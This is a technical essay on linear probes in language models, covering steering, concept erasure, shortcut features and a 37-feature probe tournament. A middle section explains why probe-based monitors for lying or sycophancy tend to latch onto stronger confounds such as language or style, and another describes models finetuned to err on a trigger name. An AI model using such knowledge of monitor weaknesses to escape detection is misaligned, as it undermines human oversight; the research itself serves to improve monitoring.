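Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the code example, adding Δμ = (2, 0) to Spanish prose at (2, 3) gives (4, 3), which is exactly Spanish code. The logistic direction, scaled as Marks and Tegmark scaled theirs, is (1, −1), and adding it instead gives (3, 2). This equals a + (2/3)c, so the activation now represents code but has also moved a sixth of the way from Spanish to English. The side effect is small here because c is long. If c were (1, 1), adding the same vector would move the activation halfway to English.

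The research group EleutherAI gave a more general argument for steering with Δμ. The vector the network uses to read the concept is unknown, but suppose the readout is linear and predicts the labels better than any constant would. Then the readout vector must have a positive inner product with Δμ. Otherwise the positives' mean score would be no higher than the negatives'. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that class's mean score, so if the positives' mean were no higher, some constant score would do at least as well as the readout. Adding Δμ therefore raises the score of every linear readout that beats a constant, while adding a vector in any other direction lowers the score of at least one of them.

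The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size, because a readout can be almost perpendicular to Δμ. It also doesn't cover how the network uses the score afterwards.

The gap between tracking a concept and influencing the model's output may matter a good deal. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces which internal features of two small language models feed a probe's score and which feed the choice of the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that fed only a toxicity probe cut its score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those that fed only the token choice changed the token in every case and left the toxicity score roughly unchanged. Part of this separation comes from how the features were selected, because the first group excludes any feature that the tracing had linked to the token. Still, the result shows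 that a direction can track a concept well and have little influence on the next token, even if no other feature overlaps with it. A failed steering attempt is therefore not good evidence that a probe has found the wrong feature.

### What follows for erasing a concept

Erasing a concept means editing activations so that a linear probe can no longer find it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear predictor beats a constant under any convex loss if and only if the class means are equal. If the means are equal, every linear probe has the same mean score in both classes, and by the convexity argument above, a constant equal to that score does at least as well. If the means differ, a logistic probe can beat the best constant, because starting from that constant and w = 0, moving w in the direction of Δμ initially lowers the loss.

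A linear edit therefore hides a two-class concept from linear probes if and only if it maps Δμ to zero. Many edits do this, and the method that gives *LEACE* its name (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one that changes the activations least in mean square. For two classes the formula becomes

x → x − Δμ·[v·(x − μ̄)]/(v·Δμ), with v = Σₓ⁻¹Δμ

Both kinds of vector from Haufe and colleagues appear here. The extraction weights v measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and the edit subtracts that amount along the pattern Δμ. In the code example, with activations s·a + t·c, it compares with two simpler edits as follows:

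| Edit | What remains | Can a linear probe find code? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component along the logistic direction (1, −1) | s(0.5, 0.5) + t(3, 3) | yes |
| Remove the component along Δμ | t(0, 3) | no |
| LEACE | t(3, 3) | no |

Removing the logistic direction leaves class means that still differ by (1, 1), so a newly trained probe would detect code again, though less reliably. Removing the component along Δμ hides code but also removes half of the squared length of the language feature, which LEACE leaves intact.

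If each text's label is available during the edit, s doesn't have to be estimated from a noisy activation. In a later post, EleutherAI derived the best edit for this case, which for a binary concept also moves activations along Δμ. Under the additive model with balanced classes, this edit subtracts s·a from each activation and leaves the noise unchanged.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful when the class means are equal. Suppose the negatives all score 0, while three-quarters of the positives score 1 and the rest score −3. Both classes average 0, yet this score has an AUROC of 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced set correctly. Logistic regression would still give w = 0, because the few large errors cancel out the many small successes. A researcher who checks an erasure only by retraining a logistic probe could therefore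 miss information that a simple threshold would detect.

### Which probe transfers better?

Which probe should do better on new data depends on what varies in that data, as well as on the overlap. If the new texts vary in language as the training texts did, the fitted probe (1, −1) cancels that variation and is right every time, while the mean-difference probe is right half the time. If the new texts are all in one language and σ² = 1, the fitted probe has no language variation to cancel and only weakens the signal relative to the noise. With a suitably adjusted threshold, the fitted probe is then 76% accurate and the mean-difference probe 84%. Tilting the probe away from language also tilts it towards other features. If the new texts are in one language but vary in formatting, along the vector (0, 1), the mean-difference probe ignores formatting, while the fitted probe responds to it as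 strongly as to code.

Experiments comparing mean-difference and logistic probes have had mixed results. Marks and Tegmark found that mean-difference probes transferred about as well as logistic ones in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, but worse in the 7B model. In medical experiments by Mishra and colleagues, mean-difference probes transferred better to clinical notes, but the two methods had almost the same average across all writing styles.

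Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) make the broadest comparison in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They finetuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the first digit of Bob's answer was one too high. They trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts, where the model answered correctly, and tested them on hard questions in Bob's contexts. A probe that tracked the correct answer would still work there, whereas one that tracked the model's upcoming output would follow Bob's errors.

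In an early version of the study, which used only addition, the mean difference did best, with an AUROC of 0.81. In the later version, with 12 datasets and 96 finetuned models, the probes did almost equally well. Mallen and colleagues compare each probe with one trained on Bob's wrong labels (an AUROC of 0.53 on average) and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts (0.87), and report how much of the gap between those two it recovers. The "overall" column below gives their averages. The other two columns are simple averages of their results by dataset, leaving out the datasets on capitals and authors, where the gap is too small for the measure to mean much.

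| | Arithmetic (5 datasets) | Facts and language (4 datasets) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The mean difference led overall by about 0.003 AUROC. It did better than logistic regression on all five arithmetic datasets and worse on the other four, so the early result seems to have depended on the choice of task. The best method overall was logistic regression on a different input, which combined the activations from appending the true answer and the false answer to the same question. It recovered 0.75 of the gap, compared with 0.72 for the mean difference on that input.

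Linear discriminant analysis did worst of the three, even though it is the optimal classifier when the data are normally distributed with a known, shared covariance. The shift from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones may have changed which features interfere with the answer. A poor estimate of Σ is another likely cause, since Mallen and colleagues trained on at most 4,000 examples and the larger models' activations have 4,096 or more coordinates. Their logistic probes had an L2 penalty, which limits the effect of a poor estimate, and the mean difference doesn't use Σ at all. Trying several penalties on the same activations would help separate the two explanations, particularly if the test also included new questions from Alice's contexts.

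## Which of two perfectly correlated features does a probe follow?

When two features are perfectly correlated, a mean-difference probe follows the one with the longer feature vector. Overlap between the vectors doesn't affect which feature the probe follows, although it caused the probe's errors when the features were independent.

### The longer vector decides

Suppose again that all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The training cells have mean activations b + a + c and b − a − c. These differ by 2(a + c), so the mean-difference probe has w = a + c up to scale, and the midpoint between the means is b. English code has mean activation b + a − c, and its score relative to the midpoint is

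(a + c)·(a − c) = |a|² − a·c + c·a − |c|² = |a|² − |c|²

If a is longer, the score is positive and the probe classifies English code as code. If c is longer, the score is negative and the probe classifies English code as prose because it is in English. Spanish prose, at b − a + c, gets the opposite score, so the probe follows the same feature in both cases where the features conflict.

Let |a| = 1 and |c| = 3. English code then scores 1 − 9 = −8 and Spanish prose scores +8, whatever the angle between the vectors. The angle does affect the scores of the training cells and how widely the noise spreads all the scores. With σ = 3 and normally distributed noise:

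| Angle between a and c | Mean score, Spanish code | Mean score, English code | Accuracy on training cells | Conflict texts classified by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 13 | −8 | 89% | 77% |
| 90° | 10 | −8 | 85% | 80% |
| 120° | 7 | −8 | 81% | 84% |

At 120 degrees, the probe is better at telling Spanish from English in the conflict cells than at separating its own training classes.

The probe's response to code is w·a = |a|² + a·c, and its response to language is w·c = |c|² + a·c. Overlap between the features adds the same amount, a·c, to both responses. The score of English code is the response to code minus the response to language, so the overlap cancels and leaves |a|² − |c|². The four cell means are the corners of a parallelogram, with the training cells at the ends of one diagonal and the conflict cells at the ends of the other. The diagonals are perpendicular only if the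 sides have equal length. In that case the conflict cells score 0, as they did for the weight vector (2, 2) in the first example.

### From lengths to strengths

If the noise is equal in every direction, a logistic probe trained on many examples has the same direction as the mean difference, so it follows the same feature. With normally distributed noise and no penalty, its weight vector is 2(a + c)/σ², and the mean score of English code is

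2|a|²/σ² − 2|c|²/σ² nats

Each feature contributes one number, its feature strength, which doesn't depend on the feature it is paired with. The difference between two strengths predicts which feature a classifier follows, and by how much. With σ = 2 and the same lengths as before, code has a strength of 0.5 and Spanish 4.5. English code therefore gets 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 nats, or odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of prose.

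With a penalty, strengths are only approximately additive. In the absence of noise, the formula for w derived from the logistic objective reduces to w = r(a + c)/(2τ), where r is again the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label. The training score m then satisfies

m(1 + e^m) = |a + c|²/(2τ)

so when the penalty is weak, m grows only about as fast as the logarithm of |a + c|². Take three perpendicular feature vectors with lengths 1, 3 and 6, and set τ to 0.0005, which is scikit-learn's default for 1,000 examples:

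| Lengths of the two vectors | Training score (nats) | Margin on conflict cells (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 and 6 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 and 6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |

The probe follows the feature with the longer vector every time. Assigning each feature a single number for its strength gives the right ranking but overstates the largest margins. If strengths were exactly additive, the last margin would be 5.8 + 5.1 = 10.9 nats, which is more than the actual margin.

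### Unequal noise and reversed correlations

When the noise is larger in some directions than in others, the ridge probe has w ∝ M(a + c), with M = (Σ + λI)⁻¹. Since M is symmetric, aᵀMc equals cᵀMa, and the cross terms cancel again:

(a + c)ᵀM(a − c) = aᵀMa − cᵀMc

At λ = 0, this compares the lengths of the two vectors after whitening, so a shift along a noisy direction counts for less. A feature with a greater whitened length is also easier to detect. If the companion stays fixed and the noise is normal, the best linear detector of code has accuracy Φ(√(aᵀΣ⁻¹a)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An unpenalised probe therefore follows the feature that is easier to detect on its own. Under a heavy penalty, the probe instead follows the feature that moves the activations further.

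An unpenalised probe and a heavily penalised one can follow different features. Let a = (1, 0) for code, c = (0, 3) for Spanish, and Σ = diag(0.25, 9). On its own, code is detectable with 98% accuracy and Spanish with only 84%. The squared whitened lengths are 4 for code and 1 for Spanish, so the unpenalised probe follows code. The ordinary squared lengths are 1 and 9, so a probe with a large λ follows Spanish. The switch happens at λ ≈ 0.84. Raising the penalty to prevent overfitting may therefore also change which feature the probe follows.

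Reversing the correlation shouldn't change the winner. Suppose the positives are now English code and the negatives are Spanish prose. The mean-difference probe becomes w = a − c, and Spanish code, which is now a conflict cell, scores

(a − c)·(a + c) = |a|² − |c|²

as before. If the vectors overlap, a − c and a + c have different lengths, so the effect of the noise and the size of a logistic probe's scores may change, but the sign of the mean score does not. When the noise is unequal, the result also requires both training sets to have the same within-class covariance.

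Predicting which feature a probe will follow requires knowing the lengths of a and c separately, but the training data give only their sum. A balanced set with texts from all four cells, like the one in the example of independent features, gives both lengths. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses the same additive model and makes a similar point about estimating a concept's direction. On a balanced contrastive set, the unwanted concept varies independently of the intended one, even if the two are perfectly confounded in the training data. Someone with a large balanced set could train the probe on it, so the length rule is more useful for explaining an existing probe or for judging which accidental correlations would be most dangerous.

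### A tournament of 37 features

A forum post from August 2026 describes a direct test of these predictions on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. The author chose 37 binary text features, including language, the presence of code, hedging, passive voice, leetspeak (digits in place of some letters), a single planted string of random characters, lying and sycophancy. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could fill all four cells of a two-by-two grid of the features' values. The author trained probes on each diagonal of each grid, which gave 1,326 contests between features.

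Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each passage on a given topic with two given feature values. The two classes shared a pool of topics, so the topic carried no information about the label. A short program added the mechanical features, such as leetspeak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each passage and judged the two features separately, to check that the passage belonged in its cell. Passages had matched lengths in the conflict cells but not in the training cells. The main probe was a regularised logistic probe on activations averaged over all tokens in a passage.

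The result of a contest is the log-odds in favour of one feature over the other, averaged over the two conflict cells. For example, if English code gets −6 nats and Spanish prose gets +4 nats, language wins by 5 nats. Using both cells removes the effect of a misplaced threshold. Raising the intercept by 1 would change the scores to −5 and +5, but language would still win by 5.

The author then used least squares to fit one strength per feature, so that the differences between strengths matched the contest results as closely as possible. Chess ratings are similar in that each player has one number, and the expected result of a game depends on the difference between the two players' numbers. To test the strengths, the author left out each pair in turn, refitted the strengths, and predicted the result for that pair. The table also shows results for finetuned classifiers, for which the author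 trained the whole model to label the passages.

| | Probes | Finetuned classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out R² | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| Transitive triples | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Rank correlation with four other models | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

R² is the share of the variation in results that the predictions explain. A triple is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, while the length rule produces none because lengths can always be ordered. The relationship between predicted and actual margins curved slightly at large differences, especially for probes. The logarithmic growth of penalised scores would produce such a curve, but it could have other causes.

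The author also measured how far each feature moved the average activations, using all four cells so that the companion feature cancelled. This mean activation difference predicted probe strength well, even for unusual features such as leetspeak, text in capitals and the random string. Passage length predicted which feature the probe would follow only 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did so 50% of the time, which is chance. A predictor based only on which words occur reached about 67%, which is understandable because some features, such as language and code, have their own vocabulary.

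The close link with activation differences supports the assumptions that averaged activations are roughly additive and that the probes pointed roughly along Δμ. An extreme penalty doesn't explain the second, because in the strong-penalty limit all the scores would be close to 0, and decisive contests had margins of 5 to 20 nats. Perhaps the penalty was strong enough to fix the direction without shrinking the scores that far, or there were few training passages relative to the number of dimensions. Or perhaps whitening would have left the features in much the same order. Comparing how well the plain and whitened lengths predict strength would help separate these explanations.

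To test whether the ranking was specific to one model, the author repeated 100 of the contests, covering all 37 features, on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. These models differ in size, and the last two also come from other developers. For probes, the Spearman correlation between each model's ranking and the original was 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. A researcher could therefore use a small model to rank likely confounders with less compute before building a probe for a larger one. Some of this agreement may come from the passages, since the model that generated them could have expressed a feature in a way that makes it easy to detect in every model tested.

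### Why the weak features matter

Leetspeak and language, which both affect nearly every word of a passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for monitoring models, because a lie detector trained on lies that also differ from the truthful texts in language or style is likely to detect the language or style instead. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the safety-related features stayed weak on the whole, though harmfulness became stronger relative to other features.

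A network can compute a feature and rely on it even if the feature's vector is short. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of bits through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Under the additive model, a balanced binary feature contributes a variance of |a|², so the easy feature's vector had a much larger squared length.

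They then trained classifiers on the frozen representations, with labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one, as expected from the length rule. When both were only weakly predictive, the classifiers used them about equally.

The ridge formula gives the same pattern. Suppose each feature has a correlation of q with the label and the two are otherwise independent. Each feature then also varies within the classes, which adds (1 − q²)(aaᵀ + ccᵀ) to the noise covariance. For perpendicular vectors, the probe's response to code is proportional to

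|a|²/(σ² + λ + (1 − q²)|a|²)

and its response to language has the same form, with c in place of a. With lengths 1 and 3 and σ² + λ = 0.1, the response to language is 1.1 times the response to code at q = 0.2, 1.4 times at q = 0.9 and 9 times at q = 1. When q is small, the longer vector brings more within-class variation along with its larger signal, and the two effects nearly cancel. At q = 1 that variation disappears, and the full difference in squared length remains.

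The length of a feature's vector therefore depends partly on how the network was trained. Lampinen and colleagues found that features that are simple, common in the training data or learned early account for more of the variance in a network's representations. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lying may be a weak feature for similar reasons, since it is harder to compute whether a sentence is true than whether it is in Spanish. No experiment has yet tested this explanation on the 37 features.

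### How finetuned classifiers differ

For the finetuned classifiers, the author showed Qwen3-1.7B each passage, asked whether it belonged to category X or category Y, and trained all the model's weights on the answers. Feature strengths again predicted the results, but they differed from the probe strengths, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.87 on the 21 features the author tried first, and most of the disagreement came from the planted triggers and safety-related features added later.

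Averaged activation differences also predicted the behavior of finetuned classifiers less well, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (0.85 for differences measured at the token just before the answer). In particular, the planted triggers had much more influence than their small effect on the averaged activations would suggest. Finetuning can lengthen a feature vector or train the model to detect a single informative token, whereas training a probe leaves the activations unchanged.

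Training can also weaken a network's representation of a feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which two features, such as shape and colour, both determined the label. They then trained linear decoders on the networks' activations. One feature was always much easier to decode than the other, which was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which was also the order of decodability in the untrained networks. The initial geometry of the activations therefore predicted which feature a network would favour, as it does for a probe, but training then increased the difference in decodability.

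Reversing the correlation sometimes changed which feature finetuned classifiers followed. A model trained on happy confident passages and sad hedged ones learned to classify by mood, while one trained on sad confident passages and happy hedged ones learned to classify by confidence. Similar reversals occurred when the author paired sycophancy with hedging or with remarks in parentheses. They were more common for features with overlapping directions, but overlap did not reliably produce them, and the author found no explanation. Probes almost never behaved this way, which agrees with the derivation.

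Finetuned classifiers also responded much more than probes when the losing feature was made more intense. For lying, this meant using passages in which every sentence was an outrageous falsehood. The change moved the classifiers towards the losing feature by 3.7 nats on average. When the original contest was nearly tied, it moved them by 6.7 nats and changed the winner 58% of the time. It moved the probes by only 0.22 nats on average and changed the winner in one of 663 contests.

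The probe result seems to conflict with the length rule, under which doubling a vector's length quadruples its strength. The likely explanation is that more blatant lies barely lengthen the vector for lying in the averaged activations. For a feature with a strength of 1 nat, a gain of 0.22 nats corresponds to a vector only 10% longer. Measuring the vectors before and after the change would test this. If this explanation is right, collecting more extreme examples of a behaviour is a poor way to make a probe follow it.

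When two features were nearly tied, about 40% of finetuning runs ended with a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every passage, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier followed. An L2-penalised logistic probe has a single best solution, so retraining it to convergence on the same data gives the same probe.

The feature a language model relies on can also change while the features it represents stay much the same. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes finetuning RoBERTa models on data in which a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word, and a grammatical feature both fit the labels. The models had learned to represent both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining. But they tended to rely on the grammatical ones only after more than a billion words, and this tendency still varied a lot between pairs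 of features.

Models show similar preferences when the ambiguous examples are given in the prompt, without weight updates. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that GPT-3 models strongly preferred to label texts by sentiment rather than by features such as punctuation. Instructions naming the intended feature often helped but could fail to override a strong preference. In the 37-feature experiment, naming the feature in the prompt also helped finetuned classifiers but had almost no effect on probes that averaged over the passage.

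### How far to trust the experiment

The tournament has not been peer reviewed. Its author designed the experiments and wrote the post, but an automated AI research system and a coding assistant did most of the work in between. The author read the system's reports and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but about 80% likely that the overall story is right.

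The author worries most about the generated passages. A language model asked to write a false passage may also change the tone or the level of detail, and a second model that checks only the two intended features wouldn't detect this. The measured strength of "lying" would then include everything else that changed. Since extra changes would usually lengthen the vector, lying by itself could be even weaker than the ranking suggests.

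The conclusions about probes deserve more confidence than those about finetuning. The derivation predicts the transitive ranking, the link to activation differences, and the finding that the direction of the correlation has no effect, and a bug would be unlikely to produce all three. No such theory predicts the reversals in finetuned classifiers or how they change with intensity, so an independent replication of the finetuning results would be more valuable.

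### The older idea of availability

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examined which features image classifiers rely on when several are equally predictive. The researchers trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the right answer, then tested them on images where these cues disagreed. Three very different kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, and this barely varied over ten random starting points. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. When Scimeca and colleagues removed the favoured cue, the networks relied on another. They attribute the order of preference to simplicity, arguing that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complex one.

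That explanation applies to networks that have to compute the cues themselves. A linear probe receives features that are already computed, and for a mean-difference probe all features are equally simple, so they can differ only in length.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. When they made a feature more available by multiplying it by a constant, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on it more than on an equally predictive feature, and sometimes more than on a feature that was more predictive. In images, a larger object had the same advantage over a smaller one. Linear models, however, showed almost no such bias.

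This apparent counterexample is consistent with the length rule because amplification in their data multiplied the noise in a feature along with its mean. Amplifying a feature 32 times makes both its vector and the noise along it 32 times larger, so its whitened length doesn't change. An unpenalised linear classifier should therefore be unbiased, as they found. On the same data, a mean-difference probe would follow the amplified feature almost exclusively, since its squared length is 1,024 times greater. Activations in a language model are probably closer to the additive model in this respect, because most of the noise around a feature comes from unrelated differences between texts and shouldn't grow with the feature's length.

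Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, but their measure of bias can't detect the effect derived here. The measure is how much the shape of a network's output function changes when one feature is rescaled. In their approximation, a linear network has only one possible output function, which is proportional to (a + c)·(x − b) in the notation used here. Rescaling a feature multiplies this function by a constant without changing its shape, so the measured sensitivity to each feature is zero. Evaluating the same function on English code still gives |a|² − |c|². For networks with ReLU units, a common kind of nonlinearity, their measure does show a bias, and its sign depends on this same difference in squared lengths.

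When two features are perfectly correlated, every training example pushes w along a + c, apart from noise, so the probe's responses to code and to language grow in a fixed ratio throughout training. This rules out another common account for linear probes, that networks learn the more available feature first and then have little left to drive learning of the other. The features can be learned at different speeds only if some training examples separate them. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks on such data, where most examples share a shortcut and a minority contradict it. The networks learn the direction of the larger groups faster, and it keeps more weight after training has converged. When the scatter within the groups is very small, however, their relative size no longer affects the final weights.

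## What changes when the correlation is imperfect?

Most collections contain some exceptions, such as a few English programs among the Spanish ones. These exceptions show that the labels follow code, not language. How much a probe learns from them depends on how many there are and on the probe's regularization penalty.

### How exceptions enter the formula

Let the label be s, as before, and let language agree with it most of the time, with correlation ρ. Take a and c to be perpendicular. Among code texts t averages ρ, so their mean activation is b + a + ρc. Prose averages b − a − ρc, and therefore

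Δμ = 2(a + ρc)

Language also varies within each class now. The variance of t among texts with the same label is 1 − ρ², so the within-class covariance is σ²I + (1 − ρ²)ccᵀ. Putting both into the ridge formula gives English code a mean score, relative to the midpoint between the classes, proportional to

|a|²/(σ² + λ) − ρ|c|²/(σ² + λ + (1 − ρ²)|c|²)

The two terms are the probe's responses to code and to language. If the difference is positive, the probe's score tracks code, and Spanish prose gets the opposite score.

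Let |a| = 1, |c| = 3, ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.1. Language then does not match the label in 5% of texts, and its variance within each class is 0.19 × 9 = 1.71. The accuracies below assume normally distributed noise and a large training set.

| λ | Response to code | Response to language | Score of English code | Accuracy on conflict cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 86% |
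| 0.14 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 2.9 | −2.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −0.59 | 0% |

The unpenalised probe follows code even though the language vector is three times as long. The exceptions add noise along the language direction, and a lightly penalised probe gives noisy directions less weight. (Whitening the activations first has much the same effect as a small λ.) Once λ is well above 1.71, this noise hardly matters and the probe again favours the longer vector. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.8% at λ = 0 to 95% at λ = 1, because conflict texts are rare.

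The switch happens where

σ² + λ = (1 − ρ²)|a|²|c|²/(ρ|c|² − |a|²)

which is 0.24 here. If the noise alone exceeds this value, the probe follows language at every λ. If |a|² is greater than ρ|c|², it follows code at every λ. As ρ approaches 1, the switching point goes to zero and the score becomes (|a|² − |c|²)/(σ² + λ), so the probe follows the longer vector whatever the penalty.

Exceptions matter even more for an unpenalised logistic probe with plenty of data. When a text's language is easy to read, knowing it can shift the log-odds of code by at most log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is 2.9 nats at ρ = 0.9. With perfect correlation, language would contribute 2|c|²/σ² = 180 nats. Code still contributes 2|a|²/σ² = 20 nats, so the probe scores English code about 17 nats in favour of code. If the intended feature contributed only 2 nats, at least 12% of the texts would have to be exceptions before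 the probe classified by that feature when the two conflict.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse a similar case for ridge regression, where the labels are a linear function of the intended feature plus label noise. They measure reliance on the companion by replacing the intended feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the model's output still varies with the original label. With more examples than coordinates and no ridge penalty (λ = 0), the expected reliance is exactly zero. In the code example, the reliance isn't zero because the code feature itself is noisy, but language's share of the score goes to zero as σ² shrinks.

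They also prove that the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising with λ. Someone who tunes the penalty on held-out data with the same correlation will therefore end up with some reliance on the companion, because that reliance improves predictions on that data.

### Why perfect separation is not enough

One might expect a probe to ignore language if code alone separates the classes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a max-margin probe can give the companion weight even then. Their lemma assumes that:

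- the activation splits into two blocks of coordinates, one for the intended feature and one for everything else;
- the intended block alone separates the classes;
- the other block separates the classes on the texts nearest the boundary of the "clean" classifier, meaning the max-margin classifier that uses only the intended block.

The activations are centred, so no intercept is needed. Under these assumptions, the max-margin classifier trained on both blocks gives the second block non-zero weight.

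The proof rotates the clean weight vector by a small angle θ towards the companion, keeping its length fixed. The nearest texts lose a fraction 1 − cos θ of their margin, which is about θ²/2, but gain an amount proportional to sin θ, which is about θ. For small θ, the gain is larger than the loss. Texts further from the boundary may lose more than they gain, but their margins are large enough to allow it.

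For example, suppose the first coordinate represents code and the second represents language. The positives are Spanish code at (1, 0.5) and English code at (2, −0.5), and the negatives are at (−1, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5). A classifier that uses only the code coordinate has a margin of 1. Rotating it 10 degrees toward Spanish raises the margin to 1.07, and the best direction, (1, 0.5), has a margin of 1.12.

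The result depends on which texts lie nearest the boundary. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, consider four cells without noise. English code and Spanish code are then equally close to the clean boundary, so no weight on language can help both, and the max-margin classifier ignores language at any ρ below 1. Kumar and colleagues show that their third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient when the intended block has only one coordinate. With continuous noise, such a block normally has only two nearest texts, one per class. At ρ = 0.9, in 90% of samples, neither of these texts is an exception to the correlation.

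The lemma doesn't determine how large the companion's weight is. Its second block also contains everything else in the activation, and with thousands of coordinates, some noise direction will almost always separate a few texts. So in practice a probe will almost certainly have non-zero weight outside the intended feature, but that alone doesn't make a code probe respond to Spanish.

### Removing a concept by repeated projection

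Iterative null-space projection (INLP) removes a concept from activations by training a probe for the concept, deleting each activation's component along the probe's weight vector, and repeating. If the weight vector tilts even modestly toward a correlated feature, each deletion also damages that feature.

Suppose we want to remove code and keep language, and the probe's direction is (1, 0.5), as in the small example. Projecting out this direction changes the code direction from (1, 0) to (0.2, −0.4) and the language direction from (0, 1) to (−0.4, 0.8). A language classifier that uses only the second coordinate was unaffected by code before the edit, but is affected by it afterward. A second projection removes what is left of both features.

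Kumar and colleagues tested this on three real text datasets and one synthetic one. They first trained a classifier for a main task on texts that all had the same value of the unwanted concept. The classifier therefore had no reason to use the concept, and removing the concept should not have affected it. In one dataset, the main task was detecting contradictions between sentences, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words. But after enough projections, accuracy on this task fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero, and accuracy on two Twitter datasets fell below 60%.

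Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. On the synthetic data, when the two labels agreed in 80% of texts, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the concept in a text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before any projection. These results also undermine "amnesic probing", which treats a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that a model was using the concept.

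On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to chance even when the two labels were uncorrelated, though it fell faster when they were correlated. Each projection removes another direction, and repeating this enough times will remove useful ones.

A more careful linear edit can't fully avoid the effect of correlation either. To hide code from every linear probe on the correlated data, an edit P, including LEACE, must map Δμ to zero, so P(a + ρc) = 0 and Pa = −ρPc. If the edit leaves any of the language vector (Pc), it also leaves a code vector (Pa) that is ρ times as long and points the opposite way. The two cancel in the class means of the correlated data, but a probe trained on balanced data would still detect code. Fitting the edit on balanced data avoids the problem, because Δμ is then 2a.

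### Why a probe memorises exceptions

How much weight a max-margin classifier gives the companion depends on how much longer its weight vector must be to classify the exceptions correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the max-margin weight vector for separating images of handwritten digits gets longer as the number of images grows, so separating a few exceptions can take a much shorter vector than separating the whole set. The classifier can therefore keep its weight vector short by using the companion for most images and adding a small correction for the exceptions.

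Let r be the length of the vector needed for the exceptions divided by the length needed for all the data, where both vectors use only the intended feature. If the companion feature takes values of ±1, its weight provably lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. When r = 0.05, the weight is at least 0.55, so changing the companion from −1 to 1 shifts the score by at least 1.1, which is more than the required margin of 1. When r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

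*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan et al., 2020) explains the correction as memorisation. In many dimensions, different texts' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one text's noise vector to w corrects that text's score and barely changes any other. A probe that relies on a clear companion has to memorise only the exceptions, whereas one that relies on a noisy intended feature has to memorise a fraction of all the texts. When exceptions are rare, relying on the companion gives the shorter weight vector.

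The exceptions are then classified well in training but not on new data. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. They weighted the four groups equally in the loss, but the worst group's test error was still above 60%, even though the training error was zero. Such weights make no difference to a linear classifier as the penalty vanishes, because it becomes the max-margin classifier whatever the weights are. Discarding examples from the larger groups until all four were equal in size reduced the worst group's error to 15.1%, although only 3.4% of the data remained.

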